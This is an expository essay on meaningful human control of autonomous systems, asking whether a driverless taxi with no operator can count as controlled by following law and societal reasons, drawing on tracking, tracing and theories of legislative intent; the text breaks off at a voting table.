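# Can an autonomous system with no operator be under human control by following law and public values?

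## Meaningful human control and its two conditions

Meaningful human control is a term from the ethics of autonomous machines. It means control that keeps a machine responsive to people's moral reasons and keeps some person responsible for what it does. The idea is fairly easy to apply when someone is at the controls, but harder to apply to a driverless taxi. The passenger chooses only the destination, and nobody sits behind the wheel or monitors the trip from an office. The car stops at red lights and keeps to the speed limit because its designers built it to obey the traffic code. The designers finished their work months ago, and the legislators who wrote the code know nothing of this trip. It is unclear who, if anyone, controls the car, yet most of what it does reflects something that the passenger, the designers or the legislators wanted.

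### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" grew out of arguments over weapons. Article 36, a non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, used it early on in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy. The British government had promised Parliament that weapon systems would always be under human control. But according to a 2011 doctrine note from its Ministry of Defence, an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire based on data from its own sensors, without a human authorising the attack, provided its controlling system properly assessed what the laws of war require.

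Article 36 replied that requiring only "human control" is too weak, since a person sets some of the parameters of any weapon's mission. It called for *meaningful* human control over each attack and set three minimum requirements. The people planning an attack must have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

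The phrase "meaningful human control" originally assumed an operator and referred to control over individual attacks. UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, pointed out that people had begun to leave out the reference to individual attacks, so one speaker might mean control over a whole weapon system and another control over a single strike. The phrase is also ambiguous when applied to cars, because a person can control a fleet without controlling each trip, or control a trip without controlling each swerve.

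### The worry behind it

A *responsibility gap* occurs when a system causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He starts with how people ordinarily assign blame for machines. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. This division depends on the operating manual, which for a candle is unwritten. The manual transfers control to the operator by specifying what the device will do.

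If a machine keeps learning while in use, no manual can reliably describe how it will behave. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss a meeting, which proves costly. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters since it went into service. The lift is a reasonable model for the taxi, since its passengers choose only the floor. Matthias thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

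Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion in its orders. He then considers whether a court should try the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself, and finds none of them satisfactory. Since he holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

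It is uncertain how much of this applies to the taxi. Sparrow's case depends on a machine that acts for its own ends, and a car designed around the traffic code is very different from that. Matthias's argument requires only behaviour that nobody could have foreseen, which machine learning can produce in a car as well as in a lift. Kozlovski (2025) notes in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that philosophers also dispute whether responsibility gaps are possible at all. Whichever side is right, people who called for "meaningful" control wanted a person who could have done something about the harm and who knew that they were responsible for preventing it.

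### Guidance control

The phrase "meaningful human control" won wide support before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) aims to provide a theory that engineers can design for, and it draws on the philosophy of free will. It starts from *guidance control*, which the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use to explain when people are responsible for what they do. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012), a chapter from a book first published in 1998, Fischer and Ravizza argue that people have guidance control over an action when the decision-making mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is their own.

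An agoraphobic who sees a stranger in trouble in the street may agree that he ought to go out and help, but be unable to do it. He lacks guidance control because he cannot act on his reasons. The test is whether the mechanism that produces his conduct would lead him to act differently, given strong reasons to do so, in a broad enough range of circumstances, though not necessarily in all of them.

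Owning a mechanism is separate from responding to reasons, because a brainwashed person may respond to reasons well through a mechanism that someone else put there. To own a mechanism, people must see that their decisions have effects in the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those effects. For example, someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin has taken responsibility for the toss and cannot later blame the coin for the result.

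The theory is compatibilist, meaning it allows for responsibility even if every human action has ordinary causes. That is an advantage for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. If responsibility required a special power of will that only humans have, handing any part of a decision to a machine might end that responsibility. Without that requirement, they can treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. This stretches Fischer and Ravizza's idea considerably, since they had a single mind in view and the mechanism here includes engineers, software, roads and rules.

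### The tracking condition

Responsiveness to reasons becomes what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracking, a word they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Their illustration is a Wimbledon final. A viewer leaves the room for coffee, comes back to see Federer serving for the match against Nadal, switches off and concludes that Federer has won. In fact rain had stopped play and the broadcaster was showing last year's final. Play later resumed and Federer did win. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but it is not knowledge, because he would have believed the same thing had Federer lost. Nozick therefore adds to truth and belief two conditionals about how things might have gone. For a person S and a proposition P:

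- if P were false, S would not believe P;
- if P were true, S would believe P.

The same pattern carries over to machines. Let R be a reason that bears on what the system should do, and A the conduct that R calls for. Then, other reasons being equal:

- if R did not hold, the system would not do A;
- if R did hold, the system would do A.

A system meets the *tracking condition* when it would act differently if the relevant reasons of the relevant people were different. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) compare such a system to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but stays put when only the humidity changes.

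The conditionals matter because good results alone do not show what a system responds to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without a mistake. It was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

They require tracking from an autonomous system, which means that it must detect the morally relevant facts, such as a child in the road, and respond to them as the relevant people have reason to want. They accept that designers must settle on some threshold of reliability. They also allow designers to change the surroundings instead of the machine, for instance by giving automated cars a separate lane so that the cars never meet a cyclist. They expect an automated car to follow all the traffic rules set by the public authority and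 some of the unwritten conventions of the road.

The definition requires the relevant reasons to be human but doesn't specify whose they must be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven name designers, programmers, legislators and policy-makers as candidates, and they accept that a system may sometimes depart from its operator's reasons if it sufficiently follows those of someone else along the chain. This leaves room for the claim that a society's reasons could replace an operator's. The reasons also need not be good. On this account, a commander who knowingly launches an unlawful attack with a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war has the weapon under control, which is part of why she is guilty.

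### The tracing condition

Ownership of the mechanism becomes the *tracing condition*. Theorists of responsibility use "tracing" for cases like the drunk driver, who at the moment of the crash is in no state to control anything. Her responsibility traces back to the moment when she chose to drink, knowing that she would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea from one person's earlier choices to many people's. At least one human being in the system's design or use must

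- understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have; and
- understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects.

A single person has to meet both requirements. Suppose a weapon's programmers know exactly where it fails but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. The condition still fails, even though the two groups together have all the needed understanding. It is less clear how deep the technical understanding has to go. Kozlovski asks whether knowing how the system typically behaves is enough or whether one needs an expert's grasp of its inner logic, and observes that the framework is deliberately vague here so that it can fit different kinds of system.

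Tracing also has a use before any accident. If it holds, someone is able and motivated to prevent the harm in the first place.

### Four cases from the road

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, give an example that meets the tracking condition. A driver called Lucy insists on steering for herself through thick fog and cannot see a wreck in her lane. The car cuts the engine and swerves gently around the wreck. It overrides her steering but follows what she wanted more, which was to get home safely.

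In 2016 a Tesla on "autopilot" drove into a lorry that was crossing the road, and the Tesla's driver died. He wanted to leave the steering to the car, and he wanted to arrive alive. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that tracking failed because the car could not respond to his wish to arrive alive. Its sensors missed the lorry, and when he did not react to its warnings earlier in the trip, it could not slow down and pull over on its own.

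Tracing would be met if, for example, a safety engineer at the manufacturer knew that the system can mistake a pale lorry for sky, had the authority to keep the car off the road in those conditions, and accepted that she would have to answer for not doing so.

Tracing may also have failed in the 2016 crash. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe how a manufacturer can know the system's limits but use terms and conditions to shift responsibility to drivers, who accept it while overestimating the car. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. Kozlovski argues that simply declaring the safety driver responsible afterwards would not satisfy the tracing condition, which requires proper training and a real technical possibility of stepping in.

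Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present tracking and tracing only as necessary conditions, so a system could meet both and still fall short of meaningful human control. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat them as criteria that a system can meet to varying degrees, and write as if meeting both gives people the control they want. Anyone who argues that the driverless taxi is under meaningful human control because it meets both conditions needs something like this stronger reading.

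### Near and distant reasons

To identify whose reasons a car follows, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. Proximal reasons, such as to brake now or steer left, are simple and close in time to the action, and the driver typically holds them. Plans, such as getting home by the ring road, are more distal. They belong to drivers and other users, and each explains a whole series of turns and speed changes. Laws, norms and values are the most distal. Governments and societies typically hold them, and they affect the car's behaviour only by constraining plans and manoeuvres. Only a reason's position relative to others counts, so a rover on Mars that obeys a steering command fourteen minutes late is still following a proximal reason. The scale does not determine which reasons should take priority. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer, as an illustration, a rule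 under which a car follows the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one, and they grant that a different policy could give users more freedom.

### Which person is missing

SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. The Tesla of 2016 was at level 2. It could steer and brake in some circumstances, but the driver had to watch the road throughout. A level 4 car does all of the driving within a specified set of conditions, called its operational design domain. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain that this domain typically covers things such as the type of road, the other road users and the weather. If the car fails or reaches the edge of its domain, it stops safely without needing a person to take over. A level 5 car does the same wherever a competent human could drive.

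The levels describe which driving tasks the machine performs, but not whether anyone is supervising it. A company can, for example, have an employee sit in a level 4 car and watch it. Here, an *operator* is a person who directs or supervises a particular system while it runs, and whose intentions its designers built it to follow. A *fully autonomous system* performs its whole task without an operator.

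| Person | What they do | In the driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Directs or supervises this car while it drives | Missing |
| Passenger | Names a destination | On board |
| Owner | Puts the car into service and profits from it | A company, elsewhere |
| Remote assistant | Answers the car's requests for help from a distance, without continuously driving or watching it | Perhaps on call |
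| Designer | Settles in advance how the car will behave | Finished before the trip |
| Regulator | Makes the rules and grants the permits | Concerned with all such cars, not this trip |

These are roles, and one person can fill several. Someone who drives her own car is both owner and operator. The passenger is the most likely to be mistaken for an operator, because she starts the trip and chooses the destination. But as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio observe, people who take a taxi plan to arrive somewhere without committing to a route or a speed. In an ordinary taxi, the driver decides the rest.

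The remote assistant is a borderline case. When a street is blocked and she tells the car which way to go, she is directing that particular car, if only for a few seconds. Between calls, she may not know where it is. A taxi comes close to having an operator if it calls her every few minutes, but not if it calls her once a month.

Removing the operator therefore removes the immediate intentions at one end of the scale of reasons. The passenger still has a plan, and the regulators and the public still have laws and norms. But when the taxi brakes for a pedestrian, there may be nobody who intends it to brake at that moment.

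## The argument that society's reasons can replace an operator's

When a driverless taxi brakes for a pedestrian, human reasons explain the braking even if nobody intends it at that moment. Lawmakers wanted cars to give way at crossings, and the designers built the taxi to do so. The *substitution claim* generalises from cases like this. It holds that a system can track regulatory and societal reasons instead of an operator's without loss of meaningful human control. Regulatory reasons are those that lawmakers and regulators express in statutes, rules, permits and standards. Societal reasons are the wider ones that people attribute to a public, such as shared values and informal norms, whether or not they appear in any law.

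The case for the claim lies scattered across several papers, most of them by philosophers and engineers at Delft University of Technology. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Lawmakers, regulators and the public have reasons that count as relevant.
2. A machine without an operator can track those reasons.
3. A system that tracks someone's reasons is, to that extent, under that person's control.
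4. Someone who is not operating the system can meet the tracing condition.
5. Meaningful human control requires nothing more. In particular, no human has to be present when the system acts.

If all five premises are true, a fully autonomous system can be under meaningful human control. But premises 2 and 4 concern only what is possible. A particular taxi is under such control only if it actually tracks the relevant reasons and some person understands what it can do and accepts having to answer for it.

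Premises 3 and 5 are easy to confuse. Suppose a city council lowers a speed limit and every driverless taxi in the city slows down. Someone may accept premise 3, agreeing that the council has some control over the taxis, but reject premise 5 by insisting on a further kind of control, such as an employee's ability to stop a taxi that is about to hurt somebody.

### Where the premises come from

For premise 1, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio draw on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that rules and norms are reasons for action because they organise people's smaller intentions, as plans do. A plan to be home by six settles many choices along the way, and a speed limit does something similar for a whole town. Traffic lights and road signs count too, since they reflect what road designers and policy-makers intended. On this view, several agents can control one system at the same time, and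 a controller can be a company, a society or a state. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio set aside the philosophical literature on whether groups can have intentions, and leave policy-makers and the public to decide which reasons a car should track.

The kind of reason also matters. Motivating reasons are what move people to act, and normative reasons are what count in favour of acting. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that most writers have had something like motivating reasons in mind, but that a system under meaningful human control has to track normative ones.

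Mecacci and Santoni de Sio defend premise 2 against the worry that a car cannot understand a statute. They argue that the whole arrangement of vehicles, roads, rules and people, rather than the car alone, must respond to reasons, and that the people in it can do the understanding. Calvert, Johnsen and George give an example in *Automated Vehicles*, a white paper for manufacturers and road authorities. If a car's sensors work badly in dim light, the manufacturer can restrict its operational design domain to daylight, and lawmakers can ban its use outside that domain. The car then stays off the road at dusk because it might hurt someone, even though it doesn't understand that reason. The arrangement can also change when people's reasons change. After an accident, public pressure may lead the manufacturer to update the software or the government to tighten its policy.

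Premise 3 is close to a definition in some of the texts. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe control as meaningful when a system's performance varies with the reasons of the relevant people. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, explain that this control need not be direct. A driver who turns the wheel acts on the car directly, while an engineer who wrote some of its software, or a policy-maker who regulated its use, has only a very weak causal link to what it does on a given day, but their reasons may still guide it. This view draws on an idea that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio take from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, for whom intentions matter less as causes of behaviour than as explanations that make sense of it.

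The tracing condition supports premise 4 because its wording covers people who design a system as well as people who use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airliners with collision-avoidance systems, which can steer a plane out of danger in a split-second emergency. A pilot ought to check beforehand that his equipment will let him do his duty, but he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of that checking. If they fail him, responsibility for a crash may trace back to them, even though none of them was flying the plane.

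The later Delft papers differ over a detail of premise 4. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) leaves open whether the person who meets the tracing condition must be someone whose reasons the system tracks. Mecacci and colleagues (2023) write as if that person must be. Suppose a taxi tracks the legislature's reasons, and an engineer at the manufacturer understands the car and accepts responsibility for it. The 2022 account allows the legislature and the engineer to fill these separate roles. On the 2023 wording, the legislators would be in control only if they too understood what the car can do and knew they would have to answer for it, which few legislators do.

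As for premise 5, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that a human operator must decide on each attack by an autonomous weapon shortly before it happens. They hold that people can be in control at a distance in space and time, but doubt that commanders today understand such weapons well enough, or feel responsible enough for them, to have that control. Their argument removes one possible extra requirement but leaves room for others, because they present tracking and tracing only as necessary conditions. Santoni de Sio and colleagues go further and propose that meeting both conditions is sufficient for an automated driving system to be under meaningful human control. They recognize that this departs from the older idea of control in the 1949 Geneva and 1968 Vienna conventions on road traffic, which is one operator's ability to steer the vehicle directly.

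### John's car and its two rules

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that more automation can bring more human control. The Tesla that crashed in 2016 would have braked if its driver had pressed the pedal, but it could not carry out his plan to arrive safely. A car that carried out people's plans as reliably as it responds to the pedals would need better automation.

They spell out their illustrative policy for such a car as two rules, here called the exclusion rule and the selection rule:

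- *Exclusion:* respond to a proximal reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distal reason.
- *Selection:* respond to the most proximal reason that the exclusion rule allows.

Let r₁, r₂, …, rₙ be the reasons relevant to a situation, from the most distal to the most proximal. The exclusion rule keeps a reason rₖ only if it conflicts with none of r₁ to rₖ₋₁. The selection rule then picks the most proximal remaining reason.

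In their example, John is going home late at night with his car on autopilot. The car reaches an accident and begins to drive slowly around it. John knows he ought to stop and help, but he doesn't feel like it. When the car slows further and starts to pull over, he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The dashboard warns that an emergency procedure is about to begin. The steering wheel then spins freely, the pedals stop working, and the car parks itself with its hazard lights on. It places an emergency call while a recorded voice orders John to put on his safety vest and offer help, and he gets out.

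The three relevant reasons are the legal duty to rescue (r₁), John's plan to go home (r₂), and his intention to accelerate (r₃). Accelerating away and driving home without stopping both conflict with the duty, so the exclusion rule removes r₃ and r₂, and the car acts on r₁. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that they are not campaigning for cars like this one. They argue that a car under meaningful human control should respond to some of its driver's more distal reasons "as well as" some reasons of other people in society. On this wording, society's reasons are added to the driver's rather than replacing them.

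Still, for a minute or two John is in effect a passenger, and the car is following society's reasons alone. It can do so because the duty to rescue requires a specific action, stopping at this spot. Even then, the car depends on John for part of the rescue, since an empty taxi could stop and call an ambulance but could not give first aid.

### The same rules without a driver

Now suppose the road is clear and the car is a driverless taxi. The exclusion rule works as well as before, because it never depended on John. The taxi still may not speed, run a red light or drive at a pedestrian. That leaves many options, such as travelling at forty or forty-five, leaving a long or short gap, and taking the bridge or the tunnel. With John in the car, his plans and steering would determine which of these it took. Without him, the selection rule has to use whichever reason is next in priority.

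| Situation | What the exclusion rule removes | What the selection rule picks |
|---|---|---|
| John's car on a clear road | Unlawful driving | His movements of the wheel, or his plan to get home if he makes none |
| John's car at the accident | Unlawful driving, and driving on | The duty to stop and help |
| Taxi with a passenger, clear road | Unlawful driving | Her destination |
| Empty taxi, clear road | Unlawful driving | The owner's plan for it or, if there is none, the traffic code |

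The selection rule always picks a reason, because no reason is more distal than r₁ and so nothing can exclude r₁. But the reason it picks may be too general to settle what to do. For example, the traffic code gives the taxi no reason to prefer forty or forty-five, since both are lawful. Kozlovski calls cases where the relevant reasons don't settle the matter "reasons underdetermination", and argues that they cause difficulties for both tracking and tracing.

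In practice, the designers would settle this by programming the taxi to prefer a certain speed or gap. The car could still be under human control, since Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that a company can be a controller. But this only partly supports the substitution claim, because society's reasons would rule out some actions while the manufacturer's reasons would settle much of what the driver used to choose. Mecacci and colleagues object to this transfer of power when designers teach cars to break traffic rules as human drivers do, because manufacturers have no democratic authority to decide which laws a car may ignore. Choosing between two lawful speeds seems much less worrying, though a million cars that all leave a short gap would affect everyone else on the road.

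### Whether a passenger can fill the driver's place

When the taxi has a passenger, her destination is the most proximal reason available, so it formally takes the place of the missing operator's reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio compare taxi passengers with people on trains and buses, who plan only to arrive and could not choose the route or speed. The comparison shows that people often hold a distal reason without any of the proximal reasons that would carry it out.

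The argument does not show that passengers are in control. A train does not track its passenger's plan, since it would have gone to the same town even if she had wanted to go somewhere else. A driverless taxi tracks her plan better, because it would have driven to the airport if she had asked. By the standard of tracking, she has some control over where the taxi goes, but none over how it responds to the cyclist beside it.

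Mecacci and Santoni de Sio themselves give a reason not to put much weight on a destination. They discuss the traffic psychologist John Michon's model, which divides driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvres and operational control of the wheel and pedals. If responding to a person at any of these levels were enough for control, a machine would count as under human control merely because it followed somebody's very general plan. They consider this standard too weak. People would seem to be in control while holding "very loose reins", with little understanding of how the machine carried out their plans, and it could do things they never wanted.

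This criticism may also count against the substitution claim. A statute is at least as general as a destination, and most legislators understand a taxi's software no better than its passengers do. The argument is supposed to secure tighter control by requiring that the car follow society's reasons in detail and that some person meet the tracing condition, so it depends heavily on premise 4 once there is no driver.

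In their 2023 paper, Mecacci and colleagues suggest that a pedestrian's reasons could replace the driver's. In their example of a zebra crossing, pedestrians and cyclists are at level 1, drivers and passengers at level 2, vehicle designers at level 3, and the road authority at level 4. As a rule, the traffic system responds to the lowest level whose reasons fit with those of every level above it. The cars therefore stop for a pedestrian who crosses lawfully, and the system overrides any driver who wants to keep going.

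If a pedestrian instead loiters on the crossing to hold up traffic, his reasons conflict with the road authority's, so priority passes to level 2. The people in the car may then honk, steer carefully around him, or let the car follow its programming. The car must still not hit him, because the higher levels rule that out. So when a driverless taxi brakes at a crossing, the pedestrian in front of it may want it to brake at that moment.

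It would be strange to call her the taxi's controller, though, and Mecacci and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They say designers should make sure the system never responds to people who fail the tracing requirements, and they ask how suitable a pedestrian is for a major role in controlling traffic. They leave the answer partly to research and suggest educating pedestrians about automated traffic. But a car ought to stop for a four-year-old, who would fail those requirements. The car is probably better described as following the reasons of lawmakers and designers, to whom the child's safety matters, so the burden of control falls back on them.

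### Three versions of the claim

People who say that society's reasons can replace an operator's may mean any of three things.

- **Tracking alone is enough.** If a driverless system tracks society's reasons, it is under meaningful human control, whether or not anyone meets the tracing condition. This version drops premise 4 and rewrites premise 5 so that control requires only tracking.
- **Tracking and tracing together are enough.** The system must track society's reasons, and someone must understand it and accept responsibility for it, but nobody has to operate it. This version needs all five premises.
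- **An operator is needed less, but still needed.** Tracking society's reasons lets people hand over most of the work to a machine, but someone must direct or supervise it at least some of the time. This version can accept the first four premises and rejects premise 5.

None of the Delft authors is committed to the tracking-only version. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rule it out. They write that a system is not under meaningful human control if nobody with the relevant understanding stands behind it, however well it responds to reasons. They compare such a system to a brainwashed person. Mecacci and colleagues come close to the tracking-only version when they say that people can be in control of intelligent systems by "merely" having them reliably aligned with their reasons, but they later add that a system secures moral responsibility only to the extent that it also meets the tracing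 condition. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) bases guidelines for everyday driving on the tracking condition, but those guidelines are not a theory of when people control a car.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept, in principle, the version that combines tracking and tracing. They write that people who neither drive nor supervise a vehicle can have control over it if it is designed to respond to their intentions and plans. The clearest statement is in the 2023 paper, which holds that if a system as a whole responds to some people's reasons, and those people meet the tracing requirements, it is under their control even when they are not actively doing anything. Mecacci and colleagues add that people can reach a fairly high degree of control over fully automated vehicles. They would bring back a driver only where that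 is the best way to satisfy the two conditions.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues also extend the theory to fully autonomous machines, although most of their methods concern cars with drivers. For the tracing condition, they use a scoring table with a six-point scale, on which assessors rate four things:

- whether anyone exercises operational control;
- how far a human is involved;
- how well that person understands the system;
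- how well they understand their moral responsibility for it.

Assessors score each item for the best-placed person, and the lowest of the four scores is the final score. A car that either a human or the software can drive scored 5, 4, 2 and 2 out of 5, so its final score was 2. Under this table, distance would lower a driverless taxi's score. If assessors rated a faraway designer's involvement at 1 and found nobody more involved, the final score could not be higher than 1, however well she understood the car.

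The closest they come to testing a driverless car is a mathematical model of a highly automated car that gradually learns to overtake a cyclist while aiming to stay safe and arrive on time. They had to leave out the changing influence of societal values because expressing it in equations would be an enormous task, so the model omits much of what would have to replace the operator. They leave remotely supervised cars at level 4 to future research. More recent work has also focused on drivers. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) accepts that control may be spread over governments, regulators, manufacturers and drivers, but studies only the driver of a partially automated car. The case for control without an operator therefore rests on the theory and has almost no experimental support so far.

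Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are more cautious than some of their successors. They let a system depart from its operator's reasons at times, but do not say that operators are unnecessary. They also leave open the conceptual possibility that highly autonomous weapons could one day be under meaningful human control, given technical and institutional progress and suitable limits on their use. Their position is compatible with the version of the argument that combines tracking and tracing, but does not require it.

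Calvert and colleagues are less clear about whether an operator is needed. They want humans to remain in control "even if not operationally", which suggests that no operator is necessary. But they also say that a person must always oversee the vehicle, directly or indirectly, and be responsible for it. This could be the passenger, an employee in a control centre or, more indirectly, the programmer. If a programmer who finished her work months ago still counts as overseeing the car, they hold that tracking and tracing are enough. But if overseeing the car means monitoring it while it is on the road, they think that it still needs an operator some of the time.

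One of their examples points towards the second reading. Double-parked cars block a street, and an automated car can get past only by crossing a solid white line, which its safety settings forbid. The car waits until someone at a traffic management centre, briefly acting in a role very like an operator's, gives it permission to cross in that particular situation.

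## Whether a society has reasons a machine could follow

Premise 1 of the argument for substitution holds that lawmakers, regulators and the public all have reasons that count, so a car without an operator still has somebody's reasons to follow. But members of a parliament disagree with one another, as do members of the public, whereas the employee who lets a car cross a white line has a single view of the street.

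Mecacci and Santoni de Sio support this premise with Raz's view that rules and norms are reasons for action. But Raz's view concerns the people who live under a rule. A speed limit of thirty gives a driver a reason to slow down, whoever set it and whatever they were thinking. The tracking condition is about the people whose reasons the car follows, and a speed limit can give drivers a reason without being a reason that a parliament has. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio connect the two kinds of reason by treating traffic norms as reflecting what policy-makers or even a whole society intend, which works only if groups can have intentions.

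Whether a society has a mind of its own hardly matters when people agree. Nearly everyone wants cars to stop for a child in the road, so a car that stops for one is following the reasons of millions of individuals. It is harder to say whose reasons a car is following when people disagree or have never thought about the case.

### How a group could have reasons

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have a theory of when it is literally true that a company wants something or a court thinks something. *Collective Wisdom*, which follows their theory, gives a random crowd of pedestrians in a town centre as an example of a group too loosely connected to be an agent. To be an agent, a group needs some organised way of forming joint judgements, such as the votes or deliberation procedures that courts and expert panels have.

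Collins and Tan, in *Legislative Intent and Agency*, apply this approach to parliaments. They define an intention by what it does. Someone who intends to eat cake is disposed to put cake in her mouth, believes that she can eat it and prefers eating it to not eating it. This definition does not require a brain. If a legislature has enough connected commitments and tends to make them more coherent over time, it has what Collins and Tan call a rational point of view. The intention behind a statute then depends on how it fits with the legislature's other commitments, and may differ from what any member thought. On this account, a new rule about automated cars at crossings would take some of its meaning from older laws that protect pedestrians.

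The legal philosopher Richard Ekins gives a legislature's members a larger role. According to Brand's review of his 2012 book, both titled *The Nature of Legislative Intent*, Ekins begins with a prince who makes law alone, considering the reasons for changing the law and adopting a coherent plan. Ekins argues that an assembly can do the same because all its members, including those who vote against a bill, have a standing intention that it should pass if it gets enough votes. On this view, the legislature can act on a plan whose details most members don't know. New Rambler Review's *The Best of All Possible Congresses* expresses doubt that real legislators refrain from frustrating one another's lawmaking, but accepts that Ekins may be right at a high level of generality. For instance, members don't usually insist that an opponent's vote doesn't count.

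Ekins builds on Michael Bratman's theory of shared intention, which requires people's individual intentions to interlock in particular ways. *The Normative Construction of Legislative Intent* objects that theorists designed such accounts for small groups and that there is little reason to expect a legislature to meet their conditions. *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent* instead adds up the members' separate intentions, which need not interlock. But Collins and Tan point out that many legislators have no view of a bill's details, so there may be little to add up.

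### Why many lawyers doubt that legislatures intend anything

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1992 that Congress is a "they", not an "it", and called legislative intent "an internally inconsistent, self-contradictory expression". One of his reasons is that legislators sometimes contradict themselves on purpose. In Jorgensen and Shepsle (1994), *A Comment on the Positive Canons Project*, two factions need each other's votes to pass a clean-air law. One insists on full protection for the nation's air, while the other wants to permit some pollution in pristine areas. When they can't agree on a compromise, they write both positions into the statute and leave the courts to choose between them. Each faction would rather gamble on a judge than accept half of what it wants, which Jorgensen and Shepsle compare to preferring a 50-50 chance of $100 to a certain $50.

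Suppose a traffic statute contains such a bargain. One part requires automated cars to stay behind cyclists on narrow roads, and another requires them never to hold up a line of traffic. An automated taxi with a slow cyclist ahead and ten cars behind cannot determine what the legislature wanted it to do, because the legislators deliberately left that undecided.

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron reaches a similar view by a different route. He treats a legislature as a voting machine and a statute as its output, which people can read by the ordinary meanings of its words without asking what anyone intended. Ekins replies that nobody can understand language without some idea of what its users intend. But Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds doubts about legislative intent in several otherwise opposed schools of legal interpretation, which all start from the idea that Congress has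 no subjective intention about the difficult issues that usually reach the courts. This claim is narrower than denying that legislatures ever intend anything, but a driverless car needs guidance on difficult issues too.

Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, accepts Shepsle's conclusion about Congress but not his reasoning. Doerfler thinks a group can have an intention without anyone adding up its members' attitudes. For example, a company can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its members have never heard of, because they share an intention to leave legal strategy to the company's chief lawyer. Members of Congress have not similarly agreed to treat a bill's sponsors as authorities on what it means. Doerfler concludes that Congress can intend little more than to enact a certain text.

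Doerfler nevertheless thinks that readers have to treat statutes as if somebody had meant something by them. Under the American War Powers Resolution, the president must withdraw forces from hostilities within sixty days unless Congress "has declared war". Everyone takes this to mean a declaration for the hostilities in question, not the 1941 declaration against Japan, because the purpose of the law is obvious. Doerfler calls legislative intent a useful fiction. When children play cops and robbers, "Mary has a gun" can be apt if Mary is holding a twig. Similarly, a claim about what Congress intended can be apt if a single author of the same text would have intended it.

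Treating the law as if it had a single author may be enough for much of what a self-driving taxi does. Even if that author is imaginary, the car's behavior depends on what legislators enact. If they had set a speed limit of twenty instead of thirty, the car would drive more slowly. It is a separate question whether following reasons that belong to no actual person could put anyone in control.

The fiction gives less help in cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose an old statute requires "the driver" who hits a parked car to leave a name and address, and an empty self-driving taxi scrapes a van. Brand suggests finding the legislators who voted for a law and had considered the kind of case at issue, then adopting the view held by the largest number of them. That method would fail here because none of them had considered a car without a driver. He adds that a prince is more likely than an assembly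 to have had a definite intention covering an unforeseen case, since one person's views conflict less often than those of a group. Brand also observes that Ekins interprets difficult statutes by their structure, purpose and consequences. A taxi's designers could reason in the same way without supposing that the legislature had intended the result.

### Three legislators and a parked van

Even when legislators have considered the exact case and all are sincere, their views may not combine into anything a machine can follow. Suppose a van blocks a lane and a driverless taxi can pass it only by crossing a solid white line. Three legislators, Ahmed, Beth and Carl, vote on whether the van is an obstruction, whether cars may cross the line for an obstruction, and whether the taxi may cross here. They agree that the answer to the third question is yes if and only if the answers to the first two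 are yes.

| | Is the van an obstruction? (P) | May a car cross the line for an obstruction? (Q) | May the taxi cross here? (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
| Carl | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

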